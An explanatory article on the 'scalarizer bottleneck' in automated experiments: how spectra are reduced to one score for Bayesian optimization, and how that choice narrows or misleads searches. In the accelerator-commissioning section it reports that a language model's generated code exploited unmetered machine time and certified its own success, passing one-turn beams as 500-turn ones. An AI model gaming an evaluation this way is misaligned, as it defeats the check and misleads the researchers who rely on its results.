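# The scalarizer bottleneck: why automated science needs a reward before it can search

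## What a scalarizer is and how an automated experiment uses it

Some laboratory instruments now run under programs that choose each measurement based on earlier ones, usually by maximizing a number. Instruments usually produce spectra, curves and images rather than a single number, so somebody has to write a rule that turns each of these into a score. Researchers in automated microscopy call that rule a scalarizer. The scalarizer bottleneck arises because writing the rule takes expert knowledge of the sample, which the expert has to supply before the search has shown what the sample contains.

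### From an image to the next measurement

*Experimental discovery of structure-property relationships in ferroelectric materials via active learning* (Liu, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) shows where the number enters an automated experiment. The team examined a thin film of lead titanate, a ferroelectric, which is a crystal with a built-in electric polarization that an applied voltage can flip. The film divides into domains, regions in which the polarization points one way, separated by domain walls. To see the domains, the team used piezoresponse force microscopy, in which a conducting tip touches the surface, applies a small alternating voltage and measures how much the material beneath it swells and shrinks. Scanning the tip across the film gives a picture of the domains fairly quickly.

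Measuring how the polarization switches at a single spot takes longer. The tip sweeps a second voltage up and down while the microscope records the response. Because the polarization lags behind the voltage, the recorded response traces a closed curve called a hysteresis loop, whose shape depends on nearby walls and defects.

The image measured 256 by 256 pixels and offered 237 by 237 places to record a loop, about 56,000, but the run was limited to 200 loops. A microscope can record loops over a dense grid, and the same team had 10,000 from such a grid to test its software on. But *Bayesian Active Learning for Scanning Probe Microscopy* (Ziatdinov, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a review of these methods, gives two reasons to avoid dense grids. They take a long time, and each measurement can alter the tip or the material. The change may be a small, reversible shift of the domains. In nanoindentation,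 which tests a surface's hardness by pressing a point into it, each measurement leaves a permanent dent, so a dense map is impossible.

So the program had to choose its 200 places, and it did so in a loop:

1. It cut the image into overlapping patches of 20 by 20 pixels, one for each place the tip could go. All the patches were available from the start.
2. The tip went to a random location and recorded a hysteresis loop.
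3. The scalarizer reduced the hysteresis loop to one number, the area inside the curve.
4. A surrogate model, a cheap statistical stand-in for the experiment, trained on every pair of patch and area collected so far. It then predicted the area for each patch that had no measurement yet, and attached an uncertainty to each prediction.
5. An acquisition function combined the prediction and the uncertainty into a score for each unmeasured patch.
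6. The tip moved to the patch with the highest score and recorded a new hysteresis loop, and the program went back to step 3.

The general name for this procedure is Bayesian optimization. Step 3 takes only a line or two of code, but after it the shape of the curve has no further influence on where the tip goes. The search treats two curves of different shape but equal area as the same result. Liu and colleagues list other numbers they could have taken from the same curve: its width, the voltage at which the polarization reverses, the voltage at which a new domain begins to form, or the quality of fit to some theoretical form. A surrogate model can also predict the whole curve, but this only postpones the reduction to one number, because the program still needs a single score to rank the candidates. Ziatdinov and colleagues add that predicting whole curves usually takes too much computing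 time for a live run.

### The surrogate model

The surrogate models in this work rest on the Gaussian process, a method for estimating an unknown function from a few of its values. It begins with a vast family of functions that might be the true one and assumes that similar inputs give similar outputs. A formula called the kernel fixes how fast the similarity fades. A common one is

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−d² / 2l²),

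where d is the distance between the inputs x and x′, l is the length over which values stay correlated, and σ² sets how widely the function varies. Each measurement then eliminates the functions that miss it. Where the survivors agree, the model predicts with confidence; where they fan out, its uncertainty is large. For a new input x*, the surviving functions have a mean m and a variance s²:

m = k*ᵀ (K + n²I)⁻¹ y

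s² = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + n²I)⁻¹ k*

Here y is the list of values measured so far, K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, k* is the list of kernel values between the new input and each measured one, n² is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measured values, with weights that depend on how similar the inputs are. The second formula does not contain y, so once the kernel is fixed, the uncertainty depends only on which inputs were measured, not on the values found.

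The simplest way to use a Gaussian process on a microscope is to let x be the position of the tip. Ziatdinov and colleagues describe a run of this kind that searched for large hysteresis loops. After 40 rounds and 400 measured pixels, the model reproduced the broad features but not the fine detail around individual domain walls. They attribute this failure to the kernel, which has a single correlation length and smooths away smaller features. The method also doesn't use the image, which is available before the first loop is measured and shows where the walls are.

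Deep kernel learning repairs this. A neural network compresses each image patch into a few numbers, and the Gaussian process judges similarity by those numbers instead of by position:

k_deep(x, x′) = k(g(x), g(x′)),

where x and x′ are now patches and g is the network. Training adjusts the network and the kernel together, so as to make the measured values as probable as possible under the model. In the live lead titanate run the program trained for 200 iterations after every new loop. Two patches from opposite corners of the film can end up as close neighbors if they have the same pattern of walls and gave loops of similar area, and a measurement on one then informs the prediction for the other.

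This gives the scalarizer a second way to influence the search. The network learns which structures are alike from the scalarizer's values, so it judges similarity by loop area. Pratiush, Roccapriore and colleagues (2024) make a related point in *Building Workflows for Interactive Human in the Loop Automated Experiment (hAE)*. They note that the compressed space of a deep-kernel model depends on both the images and the spectra, whereas a network trained on images alone arranges them by appearance.

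Other surrogates also work, and sometimes work better. *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy* (Kalinin, 2026) compared three models trained on the same scalar, using a stored set of electron-microscope images and spectra: a deep-kernel model, a convolutional neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The deep-kernel model predicted best when trained on the full data set. Within the limits of a simulated session, the random forest had lower error across the specimen, but the deep-kernel model was especially good at finding the strongest response when it measured where its predictions were most uncertain. These were repeated runs on one specimen, so the ranking may not hold for others.

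### Choosing the next point

Liu and colleagues used an acquisition function called expected improvement. It is the average amount by which a measurement at a given place would beat the best result so far, with any result that falls short counting as zero:

EI = (m − b) F(z) + s f(z), with z = (m − b) / s.

In this formula, m is the surrogate's predicted mean for the scalarizer at the candidate location, s is the standard deviation of that prediction, and b is the largest scalarizer value measured so far. F is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of a value below z, and f is the standard normal density, the height of the bell curve at z. The first term grows with the predicted gain, and the second grows with the uncertainty, because a less certain prediction leaves a greater chance that the measured value will be much higher than predicted.

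Maximum-uncertainty sampling is simpler. The program measures next at

x_next = the candidate x with the largest s(x),

where s(x) is again the standard deviation of the surrogate's prediction at x. The predicted value plays no part.

The rules can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that the largest loop area so far is b = 10, in arbitrary units, and three places remain.

| Place | Predicted area m | Uncertainty s | Expected improvement |
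|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 0.76 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 0.12 |

A greedy program, which measures wherever the prediction is highest, would choose A. Expected improvement chooses B, where the predicted value is below the record but the actual result might be well above it. Maximum-uncertainty sampling chooses C. Researchers can also adjust the balance between high predictions and high uncertainty within a rule. One common variant of expected improvement subtracts a small margin from m − b, and another popular function, the upper confidence bound, adds a chosen multiple of s to the predicted mean.

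Maximum-uncertainty sampling still depends on the scalarizer, even though it ignores whether the predicted value is high or low. The uncertainty it uses is about loop area, and in a deep-kernel model the measured areas have shaped the kernel used to compute s. A film could have many unfamiliar loop shapes in a region where the uncertainty about area is low, and this rule would give no reason to measure there.

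The uncertainty is also a rough guide to learning. Kalinin checked whether a drop in a model's uncertainty after a measurement coincided with a drop in its true error on held-out data. For the random forest and the deep-kernel model, the two changes had little relation from step to step. For the convolutional network, they tended to move in opposite directions, with uncertainty falling as error rose. Measuring where uncertainty is high may still improve predictions over a longer run, which this step-by-step check could not rule out.

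Kalinin also distinguishes the acquisition function, which ranks places before a measurement, from the reward, which scores the result afterward. Earlier papers blur the two. In his search for strong responses, a measurement that sets a new record gets a reward equal to the gain, after rescaling, and any other measurement gets zero. Both the acquisition function and the reward are calculated from the scalarizer's output, and changing the acquisition function doesn't change what counts as a good result.

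### What a change of scalarizer does

Microscopes can record the hysteresis loop while the sweeping voltage is on ("on-field") or in the pauses when it is off ("off-field"). Liu and colleagues did one run of 200 measurements with each. When the scalarizer was the area of the on-field loop, the measurements clustered around walls between domains polarized up and domains polarized down. When it was the area of the off-field loop, the measurements clustered around walls where polarization pointing out of the film meets polarization lying in its plane. Liu and colleagues had not predicted this difference, but they could explain it afterwards. Polarization moves more easily near the first kind of wall, which opens the loop while the voltage is on. The off-field measurement picks up only slow changes, which suggests stronger pinning at the second kind. The two runs also took their patches from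 different images, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the scalarizer's effect.

In a second set of experiments, reported in *Automated Experiments of Local Non-linear Behavior in Ferroelectric Materials*, Liu, Kelley and colleagues (2022) measured how the response grows with the size of the alternating voltage and fitted a cubic polynomial to each curve. They used four scalarizers: the linear, quadratic and cubic coefficients, and the ratio of the cubic to the quadratic. They ran each one with three kinds of image (topography, response amplitude and resonance frequency) on two materials, for a total of 24 live runs of 200 steps each. On lead titanate, the quadratic coefficient drew most measurements to the walls between in-plane and out-of-plane domains, and the linear coefficient drew them to the walls between out-of-plane domains. This happened whichever kind of image the program used,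 so the scalarizer does seem to have caused the difference on that material.

In the other material, an aluminium boron nitride film under a platinum electrode, the measurements clustered along the boundaries between strongly and weakly responding regions when the search used the amplitude image. When it used the topography or frequency image, they mostly scattered, probably because those images show the electrode and not the film beneath it. A scalarizer can guide a search only to the extent that the image contains information about the property the scalarizer measures.

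An electron microscopy study gives a cleaner comparison of two scalarizers. In *Physics discovery in nanoplasmonic systems via autonomous experiments*, Roccapriore, Kalinin and Ziatdinov (2021) studied a flake of manganese phosphorus trisulfide, a layered magnetic material that the electron beam easily damages. Their slow measurement was electron energy-loss spectroscopy, which records how much energy the beam's electrons lose passing through the sample. Peaks in the spectrum reveal plasmons, collective oscillations of the material's own electrons. By analogy with other layered materials, the team guessed that this one might have plasmons confined to its edges, and that they would appear as a peak at lower energy than the ordinary one. So the first scalarizer fitted two peaks to each spectrum and took the ratio of their heights. The search went to the boundary between flake and vacuum, and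 within 10 to 25 spectra the model could predict rather well where the edge plasmons were. The team knew of no earlier report of them in this material. They then changed the scalarizer to the maximum intensity of the spectrum and reran the search from the same image, and most of the measurements fell on the interior of the flake.

The change can be smaller than that. In Kalinin's study the scalarizer is the total intensity of the spectrum between two energies,

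y = ∫ S(E) dE, from E₁ to E₂,

where S(E) is the intensity at energy loss E. He used the band from 0.52 to 0.70 electronvolts, and printed a second map for 0.8 to 1.0 electronvolts to show that a different band is a different scientific objective. Pratiush and colleagues had made the same point in 2024 with three bands on indium oxide nanoparticles. One band picks out an oscillation of the whole cluster, another the particles' edges, and the third their interiors. The formula stays the same throughout and only its two limits move.

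### The same part in other searches

Other automated searches have a counterpart to the scalarizer. In computer-aided molecule design, a scoring function assigns each candidate molecule a number, such as its predicted strength of binding to a protein. In AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model writes and revises programs, the user supplies an evaluator, which is code that returns a score for each candidate program. AlphaEvolve only maximizes scores, so a user who wants a faster program has to return the negative of its running time, as Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* explains. The guide suggests starting with a single score and warns that a badly weighted secondary score can lead to reward hacking, in which the search raises the score without achieving what the user wanted.

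### The word and the phrase

"Scalarizer" is largely the vocabulary of one group of researchers, first around Oak Ridge National Laboratory and later the University of Tennessee. Sergei Kalinin is an author of every microscopy paper named so far. The lead titanate paper of August 2021 uses only the verb, in explaining that a model that predicts a whole curve must have its output "scalarized" before the program can choose. In that paper, the scientist's interests are expressed through the acquisition function. Roccapriore and colleagues' paper first appeared the same month, and a later revision uses the noun "scalarizer function" for the part of the program that defines which physics is of interest.

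The May 2022 review by Ziatdinov and colleagues has the fullest definition. In it, a scalarizer converts a measured spectrum into a scalar physical descriptor, expresses how interesting the response is and acts as the reward. It can be an area or an intensity, a parameter from a physical model, a decision tree, or a neural network trained on human labels. A month later, Liu and colleagues equated the two terms by writing "reward function (scalarizer)" and extended the term to include prediction uncertainty. They also called their four coefficients "acquisition functions", which can confuse readers comparing these papers. By 2024, Pratiush and colleagues described the scalarizer as a measure of the scientist's interest in a spectrum, which a specialist in the material helps to design. They noted that earlier experiments had fixed it beforehand, and proposed letting the operator adjust it during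 the run. Barakati, Slautin and colleagues still equate scalarizer and reward in *PATHFINDER* (2026), where they write "scalarizer or reward" for the property of interest that a researcher defines from the spectra.

*Novelty-Driven Target-Space Discovery in Automated Electron and Scanning Probe Microscopy* (Pratiush, Barakati and colleagues, March 2026) defines the "scalarizer bottleneck" as "the requirement for deep domain expertise to define a reward function a priori", that is, before the experiment. Earlier papers had presented the scalarizer as a strength because it brings a physicist's judgment into the machine. The new phrase describes that same reliance on expertise as a limitation.

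Pratiush and colleagues claim that their new method "partially alleviates" the bottleneck. The method looks for scalarizer values unlike those already measured, instead of the largest one. The relief is only partial because the method still needs a scalarizer to produce those values. The researchers chose one for each of their three samples: the area of the hysteresis loop for a lead titanate film, the strength of one plasmon band for a cluster of nanoparticles, and, in the live experiment on a mixture of nanoparticles, the X-ray signal of selenium.

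## Why the objective must be fixed in advance, and what expertise that takes

A program that makes one measurement at a time must rank its candidates, but spectra can't be ranked until somebody picks a feature to compare. The program needs this ranking from its first choice onward, so an expert has to pick the feature before the run.

Many acquisition functions depend on how far apart results are, as well as on their order. Expected improvement, for example, averages the improvement over the possible results. Suppose the largest loop area so far is 4. Place A will certainly give an area of 8, and place B will give either 4 or 11 with equal chance. The expected improvement is 4 at A and 3.5 at B, so the program chooses A. If the scalarizer were the square of the area, the loops would rank the same, but the expected improvement would be 48 at A and 52.5 at B, so the program would choose B.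 The expert therefore has to decide how much better one result is than another, as well as which is better.

### Predicting the whole spectrum instead

Surrogate models that predict the whole spectrum let researchers postpone the choice of objective, but they require a lot of computation. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) notes that the time to train a standard Gaussian process with a single output grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Neighboring channels of a spectrum rise and fall together, so a model of the whole spectrum has to track how every channel of every measurement relates to every other. *Bayesian Optimization with High-Dimensional Outputs* (2021) gives the time to draw predictions from such a model as on the order of n³t³, for n measurements and t channels. For 200 measurements of 100 channels, that is 8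 trillion steps, compared with 8 million for a single output.

The same paper reduces the computation to n³ + t³ steps, or 9 million in this example, by splitting the big table of correlations into one for the measurements and one for the channels. That removes much of the objection about computing time, though *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) still describes current methods as not scaling adequately to outputs with many dimensions.

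Scarce data is a separate difficulty, because a short run may not contain enough spectra to estimate the 5,050 distinct entries in the table for 100 channels. Wakabayashi and Otsuka (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories*, warn that models with correlated outputs can mislead when data coverage is limited. They consider a separate model for each output the safer starting point for small experiments.

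Such models still need the expert's rule. The 2021 method, for example, is meant for "composite objectives", in which the user supplies a function that turns the predicted outputs into a score. Comparing whole spectra also requires a choice, of how to measure the distance between them. Pratiush and colleagues considered this approach for their novelty search but kept to a scalarizer because the result would have depended on that choice.

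### What one number leaves out

If two hysteresis loops are simplified to rectangles, one 2 volts wide and 3 units high and the other 3 volts wide and 2 units high, both have an area of 6. A search guided by area therefore treats them as the same result.

They describe different behavior. The width is the gap between the voltage that flips the polarization one way and the voltage that flips it back, and the height is the change in the material's response when it flips. The first spot switches easily and responds strongly. The second needs 1.5 times the voltage and gives two thirds of the response. Someone looking for a material that switches at low voltage would want the first, and someone studying what holds domain walls in place might want the second. A deep-kernel model trained on the areas gets no training signal to separate the two spots' image patches either.

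Adding the width as a second number would separate this pair, but it wouldn't separate every pair. A loop can be shifted off-center along the voltage axis, which physicists call imprint, and still have the same area, width and height as a centered one. Ziatdinov and colleagues note that an experimenter might well want to find the strongest imprint. A search guided by area could measure an off-center loop without going on to look for more.

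The experimenter can go back to the recorded curves later and compute anything from them, but can't recover the measurements that a different scalarizer would have prompted. A run of 200 loops on a film with 56,000 possible places leaves nearly all of the film unmeasured, and the scalarizer helps decide which places are measured.

A scalarizer is meant to discard information. Most differences between two spectra are noise or irrelevant to the question, and a search that responded to all of them would waste measurements. It is hard to know in advance which differences to ignore.

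### What the expert has to know beforehand

The expert has to know which feature of a measurement reflects the property of interest. Wakabayashi and Otsuka write that defining the objective is sometimes more important than choosing the algorithm, since the search can optimize only the quantity it receives. They list the usual ways to reduce a measurement to a single number. An X-ray diffraction pattern can become a peak position, a peak width or a measure of crystal phase purity. An optical spectrum can become a band gap or a defect signal, and a micrograph can become a particle size or a roughness.

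More isn't always better, either. A laser material may need one particular emission wavelength, and then the objective is the distance from the target with its sign reversed:

y = −|q − q_target|,

where q is the measured value. Squaring the distance gives the same ranking but makes a miss of 2 count four times as much as a miss of 1, instead of twice. Wakabayashi and Otsuka point out a further snag. The best possible score is zero, but an ordinary Gaussian process gives some probability to scores above zero, which would mean a match better than exact. One remedy is to cut off the predicted distribution at zero before computing the acquisition function.

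The expert also has to know where in the spectrum the feature lies, and whether it will stay there. Kalinin's band runs from 0.52 to 0.70 electronvolts, so a drift of 0.05 electronvolts in the instrument's energy axis would shift it by more than a quarter of its width. He lists other things that change the score even when the material stays the same, including the beam current, the exposure time and how the software subtracts the background. He also says that the band is a working target, and that identifying a particular plasmon would take a separate calibration and analysis.

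The surrogate model also needs an estimate of the noise, meaning how much the score would vary if the same measurement were repeated. Wakabayashi and Otsuka give a guide for scores rescaled to unit variance. A noise variance of 0.001 to 0.01 means a scatter of roughly 3 to 10 percent, and 0.1 means about 32 percent. The model fits random variation if the estimate is too small and smooths away real features if it is too large. The estimate need not be exact, and repeated measurements can supply it. Noise also tends to inflate the best score, since the highest of many noisy readings is likely to be partly luck.

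Some of this knowledge is hard to write down. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. An experienced researcher can recognize a curve with the wrong shape, or a result that looks too clean, without being able to explain fully how. The paper's example comes from solid battery electrolytes, where some reported conductivities reflect the shape of the sample and not the material. A scalarizer based only on the reported conductivity would still give such a sample a high score.

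### One scalarizer, two objectives

Kalinin's November 2026 study shows that choosing the scalarizer doesn't fully determine the objective. He simulated microscope sessions using electron energy-loss spectra that Roccapriore's team had already recorded from nanoparticles. The image measured 33 by 63 pixels, with spectra at 1,963 positions, 300 of which he held back to test predictions. Every search targeted the band from 0.52 to 0.70 electronvolts. No search used the comparison band, 0.8 to 1.0 electronvolts, so the study doesn't measure how a search using it would have performed.

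Kalinin varied the purpose of the sessions. Some looked for the strongest response, and measured wherever the model predicted the highest value. Others tried to learn how response depends on structure across the whole specimen, and measured wherever the model's predictions were most uncertain. Each session had 150 units of time, of which start-up took 52.6. A controller trained by reinforcement learning chose when to take a detailed image and when to take a spectrum, and set the size and speed of each image. Kalinin then judged every session against both goals. The strongest response available was 255.

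| Model | Where it measured | Strongest response found (mean) | Sessions that found the maximum | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Highest prediction | 250.3 | 2 of 12 | 35.2 |
| Random forest | Highest uncertainty | 234.8 | 0 of 12 | 34.0 |
| Convolutional network | Highest prediction | 248.0 | 0 of 12 | 40.3 |
| Convolutional network | Highest uncertainty | 249.7 | 3 of 12 | 36.6 |
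| Deep-kernel model | Highest prediction | 251.5 | 5 of 12 | 45.5 |
| Deep-kernel model | Highest uncertainty | 252.8 | 8 of 12 | 38.0 |

Of the six combinations, the deep-kernel model measuring where it was uncertain was the best at finding the strongest response. The random forest, also measuring where it was uncertain, was the best at predicting the whole specimen but the worst at finding strong responses. Looking for uncertainty found the maximum more often than looking for high values, possibly because the rule for high values was purely greedy, and a greedy search can settle on the first good region it meets. Expected improvement might have done better, but Kalinin didn't test it.

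The forest predicted better because the sessions were short. According to Kalinin's fitted learning curves, it makes half of its possible improvement after about 31 spectra. The deep-kernel model needs about 97, though it predicts better once it has the full data set. So the choice of model depends on the purpose and on how many measurements the experimenter can take.

Simple rules did well. One baseline kept the same method for choosing places but picked the imaging settings at random. With the deep-kernel model and uncertain places, its mean best response was 253.4, slightly above the trained controller's, and it found the maximum in 4 of 6 sessions, the same rate as the controller. Another baseline alternated between one clean image and one spectrum. With the random forest and uncertain places, its prediction error was 32.9, the lowest in the comparison. With the deep-kernel model, it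 cut the error from 38.0 to 33.6, close to the forest's, which suggests that poor images caused part of the deep-kernel model's error. Even choosing places at random gave a lower prediction error than the controller's greedy search with all three models, though it was much worse at finding strong responses. The trained controller's average image settings stayed close to the average of the available settings.

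In further simulations, Kalinin let the instrument drift, so that an image and the spectrum taken after it might not show the same spot. Even the best scan speed then depended on the purpose. Fast, blurry images usually helped find strong responses sooner because they left time for more spectra, while slower images could improve the predictions. Regular recalibration made the positions much more accurate but left less time for spectra. The fixed schedules were again hard to beat.

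All these sessions were run on one small specimen, and some of the differences in the table are no larger than the variation between runs. The random forest's two prediction errors, for instance, are too close to distinguish. Its two discovery scores differ by much more than that variation, and both come from the same instrument, material and scalarizer. Kalinin writes that "neither the instrument nor the predictor can supply a universally appropriate reward."

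### Weighing one property against another

Materials usually have to be good in more than one way. A transparent electrode should conduct well and let light through, and a catalyst should be active and last. The common shortcut is a weighted sum,

s = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …,

where each y is a score for one property and each w is its weight. "Scalarization" in the wider optimization literature often means this step, the merging of several scores into one. In automated microscopy a scalarizer has usually done its work before this, in producing each y from a spectrum.

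The weights are meaningful only if the scores share a scale. If one score runs from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 500, the first barely affects the total when they are weighted equally. Google Cloud's guide to AlphaEvolve recommends dividing each score by its starting value, so that all of them begin at 1. This is convenient, but it is also a judgment about priorities, because it makes the importance of each score depend on how good the first attempt was. A 0.1 gain in purity adds 1 to the normalized score if purity started at 0.1, but only 0.2 if it started at 0.5.

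A weighted sum also has a blind spot that no choice of weights can cure. Suppose three samples have these scores for conductivity and transparency, with the weights adding up to 1:

| Sample | Conductivity | Transparency | Sum with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Sum with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

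B is the only sample that both conducts and lets light through, but it never has the highest weighted sum. Its sum is 4 whatever the weights, while the better of A and C always scores at least 5. All three samples are on the Pareto front, which consists of every sample for which no other is at least as good on all properties and better on at least one. On a graph, B lies below the straight line from A to C, so the front bends inward there (it is non-convex), and no choice of weights gives a point in such a bend the highest score. If B had scored 6 on both properties, it would have won for any conductivity weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

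Other formulas can reach B. Wakabayashi and Otsuka mention one, named after Chebyshev, that minimizes a sample's largest shortfall from an ideal value on any property. With equal weights and an ideal of 10 on both properties, the largest shortfall is 10 for A and C but 6 for B. The expert still has to choose the weights and must also choose the ideal.

The alternative is to keep the scores separate and search for the whole Pareto front, using an acquisition function such as expected hypervolume improvement, which favors the experiment expected to push the front outward the most. Wakabayashi and Otsuka think this often suits competing requirements better than a single merged score, and they reserve the weighted sum for cases where one number can capture the experimenter's preference. With a Pareto search, the expert doesn't have to decide in advance how much conductivity to trade for transparency,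 but each property still needs a scoring rule, and someone has to choose from the front at the end.

### Sixteen procedures for starting an accelerator

Hellert (2026), in *Autonomous discovery of accelerator commissioning algorithms*, tried both approaches on the same kind of problem. Commissioning an accelerator means correcting a new machine's errors, in a sensible order, until a beam circulates. Hellert, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had a language model rewrite the code for one stage, capturing a stored beam in a planned storage ring. A simulator tested each version on 50 copies of the ring with different random errors.

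At first the only objective was to minimize the average number of beam injections needed for capture. Defining even this took several decisions. Capture meant that at least 80 of 100 simulated particles survived 500 turns. Hellert assigned failed runs a score of between 600 and 1,100 injections, depending on how far they had got, so that partial progress earned some credit. The published expert procedure scored 207.5, compared with 20.3 for the best version written by the model.

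The tenfold gain is partly due to the objective. Most of it came from removing cautious or redundant steps, though the model also devised a new way to recover a beam that kept getting lost. Hellert points out that the experts designed their procedure to be robust through the whole start-up and had never tried to minimize injections at this stage. Their caution may have been useful later, but the score did not account for that.

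He then added a second objective, the share of the machine's errors that the procedure corrected, and made the task harder with reversed and dead components. The program now kept every version that no other version dominated. After 200 trials it held 16. The version with the fewest injections needed 679 and corrected about as much as the expert procedure, which needed 713. The most thorough version needed 1,371, removed about two thirds of the reversed connections, and identified most of the dead position monitors. An operator can choose among these versions knowing how many injections each needs, which a single weighted score would have hidden.

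But the second objective was itself an equally weighted average of several kinds of error, such as monitor offsets, magnet calibration and the angle of the incoming beam, so one of the two scores still contained a weighted sum. It left out other errors that belong to later stages. The average also relied on the true errors, which are known in a simulator but not on a real machine. Hellert expects that automating the full start-up would mean reducing many measures of performance to a few numbers, or ideally to one.

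Writing the rules took more than one attempt. Early versions did not count the machine time that some operations would have used on a real accelerator, and the model's code exploited this. Another version let the code certify its own success, so beams that lasted one turn passed as beams that had lasted 500. Hellert counted the machine time for every such operation and moved the certification out of the code's reach. He had published the original procedure with colleagues in 2019 and knew the physics well, but he found these gaps only after the search had exploited them.

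### Where a complete check exists

Mathematics avoids much of this difficulty. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody had to decide which features of the proof mattered or how to weigh its elegance against its length. People still have to check that a theorem's statement in Lean means what mathematicians intend, but a statement is short, and once it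 is right, the computer checks everything else.

Bisht and colleagues compare formal proof with the search for new materials. A proof assistant accepts a result or returns a detailed list of errors within seconds. A quantum-mechanical calculation of a material's stability takes hours and gives only a proxy. Trying to make the material can take months, and somebody then has to interpret the outcome before it counts as evidence. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between fields with explicit signals of correctness, such as formal mathematics and programming, and laboratory fields, where samples vary and confirmation comes late.

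A complete check of a proof can reject two failed attempts without showing which came closer, and Google Cloud's guide warns that pass-or-fail scores stall a search because too many candidates tie. A program looking for a proof may therefore need a rougher measure of progress, which somebody has to design. A poor measure can only waste time, because a false proof will still fail the final check. A search run on a microscope has no such check, so a wrong scalarizer can give an excellent score to the wrong part of the sample.

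The check also doesn't help in choosing what to prove. Lean will certify a trivial theorem as readily as a famous one, and mathematicians had singled out the Riemann hypothesis long before any computer could check a proof of it. Bisht and colleagues don't dispute that AI can work autonomously in mathematics, but they regard choosing a problem as a different kind of task from solving it, one that depends on judgments of significance, feasibility and need. In battery research, software can now propose materials to meet almost any stated requirement. Before they start the program, researchers have to judge what is holding batteries back and decide whether to ask for high conductivity, stability against the electrodes or ease of manufacture.

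## How a badly chosen objective narrows or misleads a search

An objective can fail by narrowing a search or misleading it. It narrows a search when it reflects what the scientist wants but the search stays in one region and misses good or interesting results elsewhere. It misleads a search when raising the score doesn't serve the scientist's purpose, as when the search picks a battery electrolyte whose high conductivity reading comes from the shape of the sample. Spreading the measurements more widely helps against narrowing but can worsen the problem of a misleading objective, because a more thorough search is more likely to find candidates that score well for the wrong reason.

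### Narrowing in numbers

Expected improvement, the average amount by which a measurement would beat the record, can keep a search close to its early successes. Suppose the best result so far is 1.0. For a candidate much like earlier good ones, the surrogate model predicts 0.95 with an uncertainty of 0.1. For an unfamiliar kind of candidate it predicts 0.3 with an uncertainty of 0.2. The expected improvements are

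familiar: −0.05 × 0.309 + 0.1 × 0.352 = 0.020

unfamiliar: −0.7 × 0.000233 + 0.2 × 0.000873 = 0.00001

The familiar candidate scores about 1,700 times higher, although the model's uncertainty is twice as large for the other one. To match it, the unfamiliar candidate would need an uncertainty of about 0.51. Further measurements nearby will lower the familiar candidate's uncertainty and so reduce its lead, but that uncertainty would have to fall from 0.1 to below 0.018 before the program measured elsewhere. That may never happen in a run of 200 measurements on a film with thousands of similar patches.

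If the model's numbers are right, the program is choosing well, because the unfamiliar candidate has only about 1 chance in 4,300 of beating the record. But the model has little evidence about candidates of this kind, and it may be wrong about both the 0.2 and the 0.3. The scientist may also want to know what else the sample contains, which a search for the record does not reward. Kalinin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop*, an opinion piece on automated electron microscopy, reported from early experience that Bayesian optimization easily gets stuck at a local optimum, a result better than its neighbors but not the best available.

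### Keeping the objective and changing the sampling

Biswas, Vasudevan and colleagues (2024) documented this kind of false convergence in *SANE* and proposed a way around it, called Strategic Autonomous Non-Smooth Exploration. The method keeps the scalarizer but changes where the program measures.

SANE keeps a list of focus points, each a good result in a different region. Every five measurements, the program looks for a new focus. If a recent result beats the current focus, it replaces it. Otherwise, the program picks the recent result with the largest product of three numbers: its distance from the current focus, the ratio of its value to the focus's value, and its average distance from earlier focus points. The program then moves there with a probability that is higher when the result is far away and nearly as good.

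The focus points also change the acquisition function. If u is the expected improvement at a candidate, f₁ its distance from the current focus and f₃ its average distance from the earlier ones, the program ranks candidates by

u / (f₁ + f₃) in the first part of the run, and

u × (f₁ + f₃) in the second.

Dividing by distance concentrates measurements around the focus points, while multiplying by distance moves them away from those points. The researchers chose in advance when to switch. When expected improvement is negligible almost everywhere, the program ignores it and measures close to the current focus point but far from earlier ones.

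Multiplying by distance would rarely get the unfamiliar candidate in the example above chosen, because it would have to lie some 1,700 times farther from the focus points than the familiar one. The weighting helps distant candidates more when the model already expects them to be fairly good.

SANE's other component is a gate. Before the run, an expert marks each hysteresis loop in the starting measurements as good or bad. For any location, the program then compares the average distance to the good loops with the average distance to the bad ones, and heavily penalizes the location if the bad loops are closer. A second surrogate model extends this comparison over the whole search space, and the expert makes no further judgments after the run starts.

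Biswas and colleagues tested SANE on stored measurements of a lead titanate film, with loop area as the scalarizer, 30 starting points and 100 further steps. Standard Bayesian optimization with expected improvement took most of its measurements along one edge at the top left of the image, and mostly found loops with areas between 0.5 and 0.7 on their scale. All three versions of SANE also found a second region of large loops at the bottom left. The version with a relaxed gate, which kept its first map throughout, found a third. The gate was meant to keep the search on track, but the version with a strict gate, which updated the map as it went, never visited the third region because that region lay too close to the forbidden zone.

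SANE predicted the film only slightly better than the standard search did. Over the area that the strict gate allowed, its average error was between 0.059 and 0.061, compared with 0.064 for the standard search. Biswas and colleagues say that lower error was not the aim. Their evidence that SANE samples more widely is clearer, but it comes from a few stored data sets. The penalty for crossing the gate also needs tuning for each problem.

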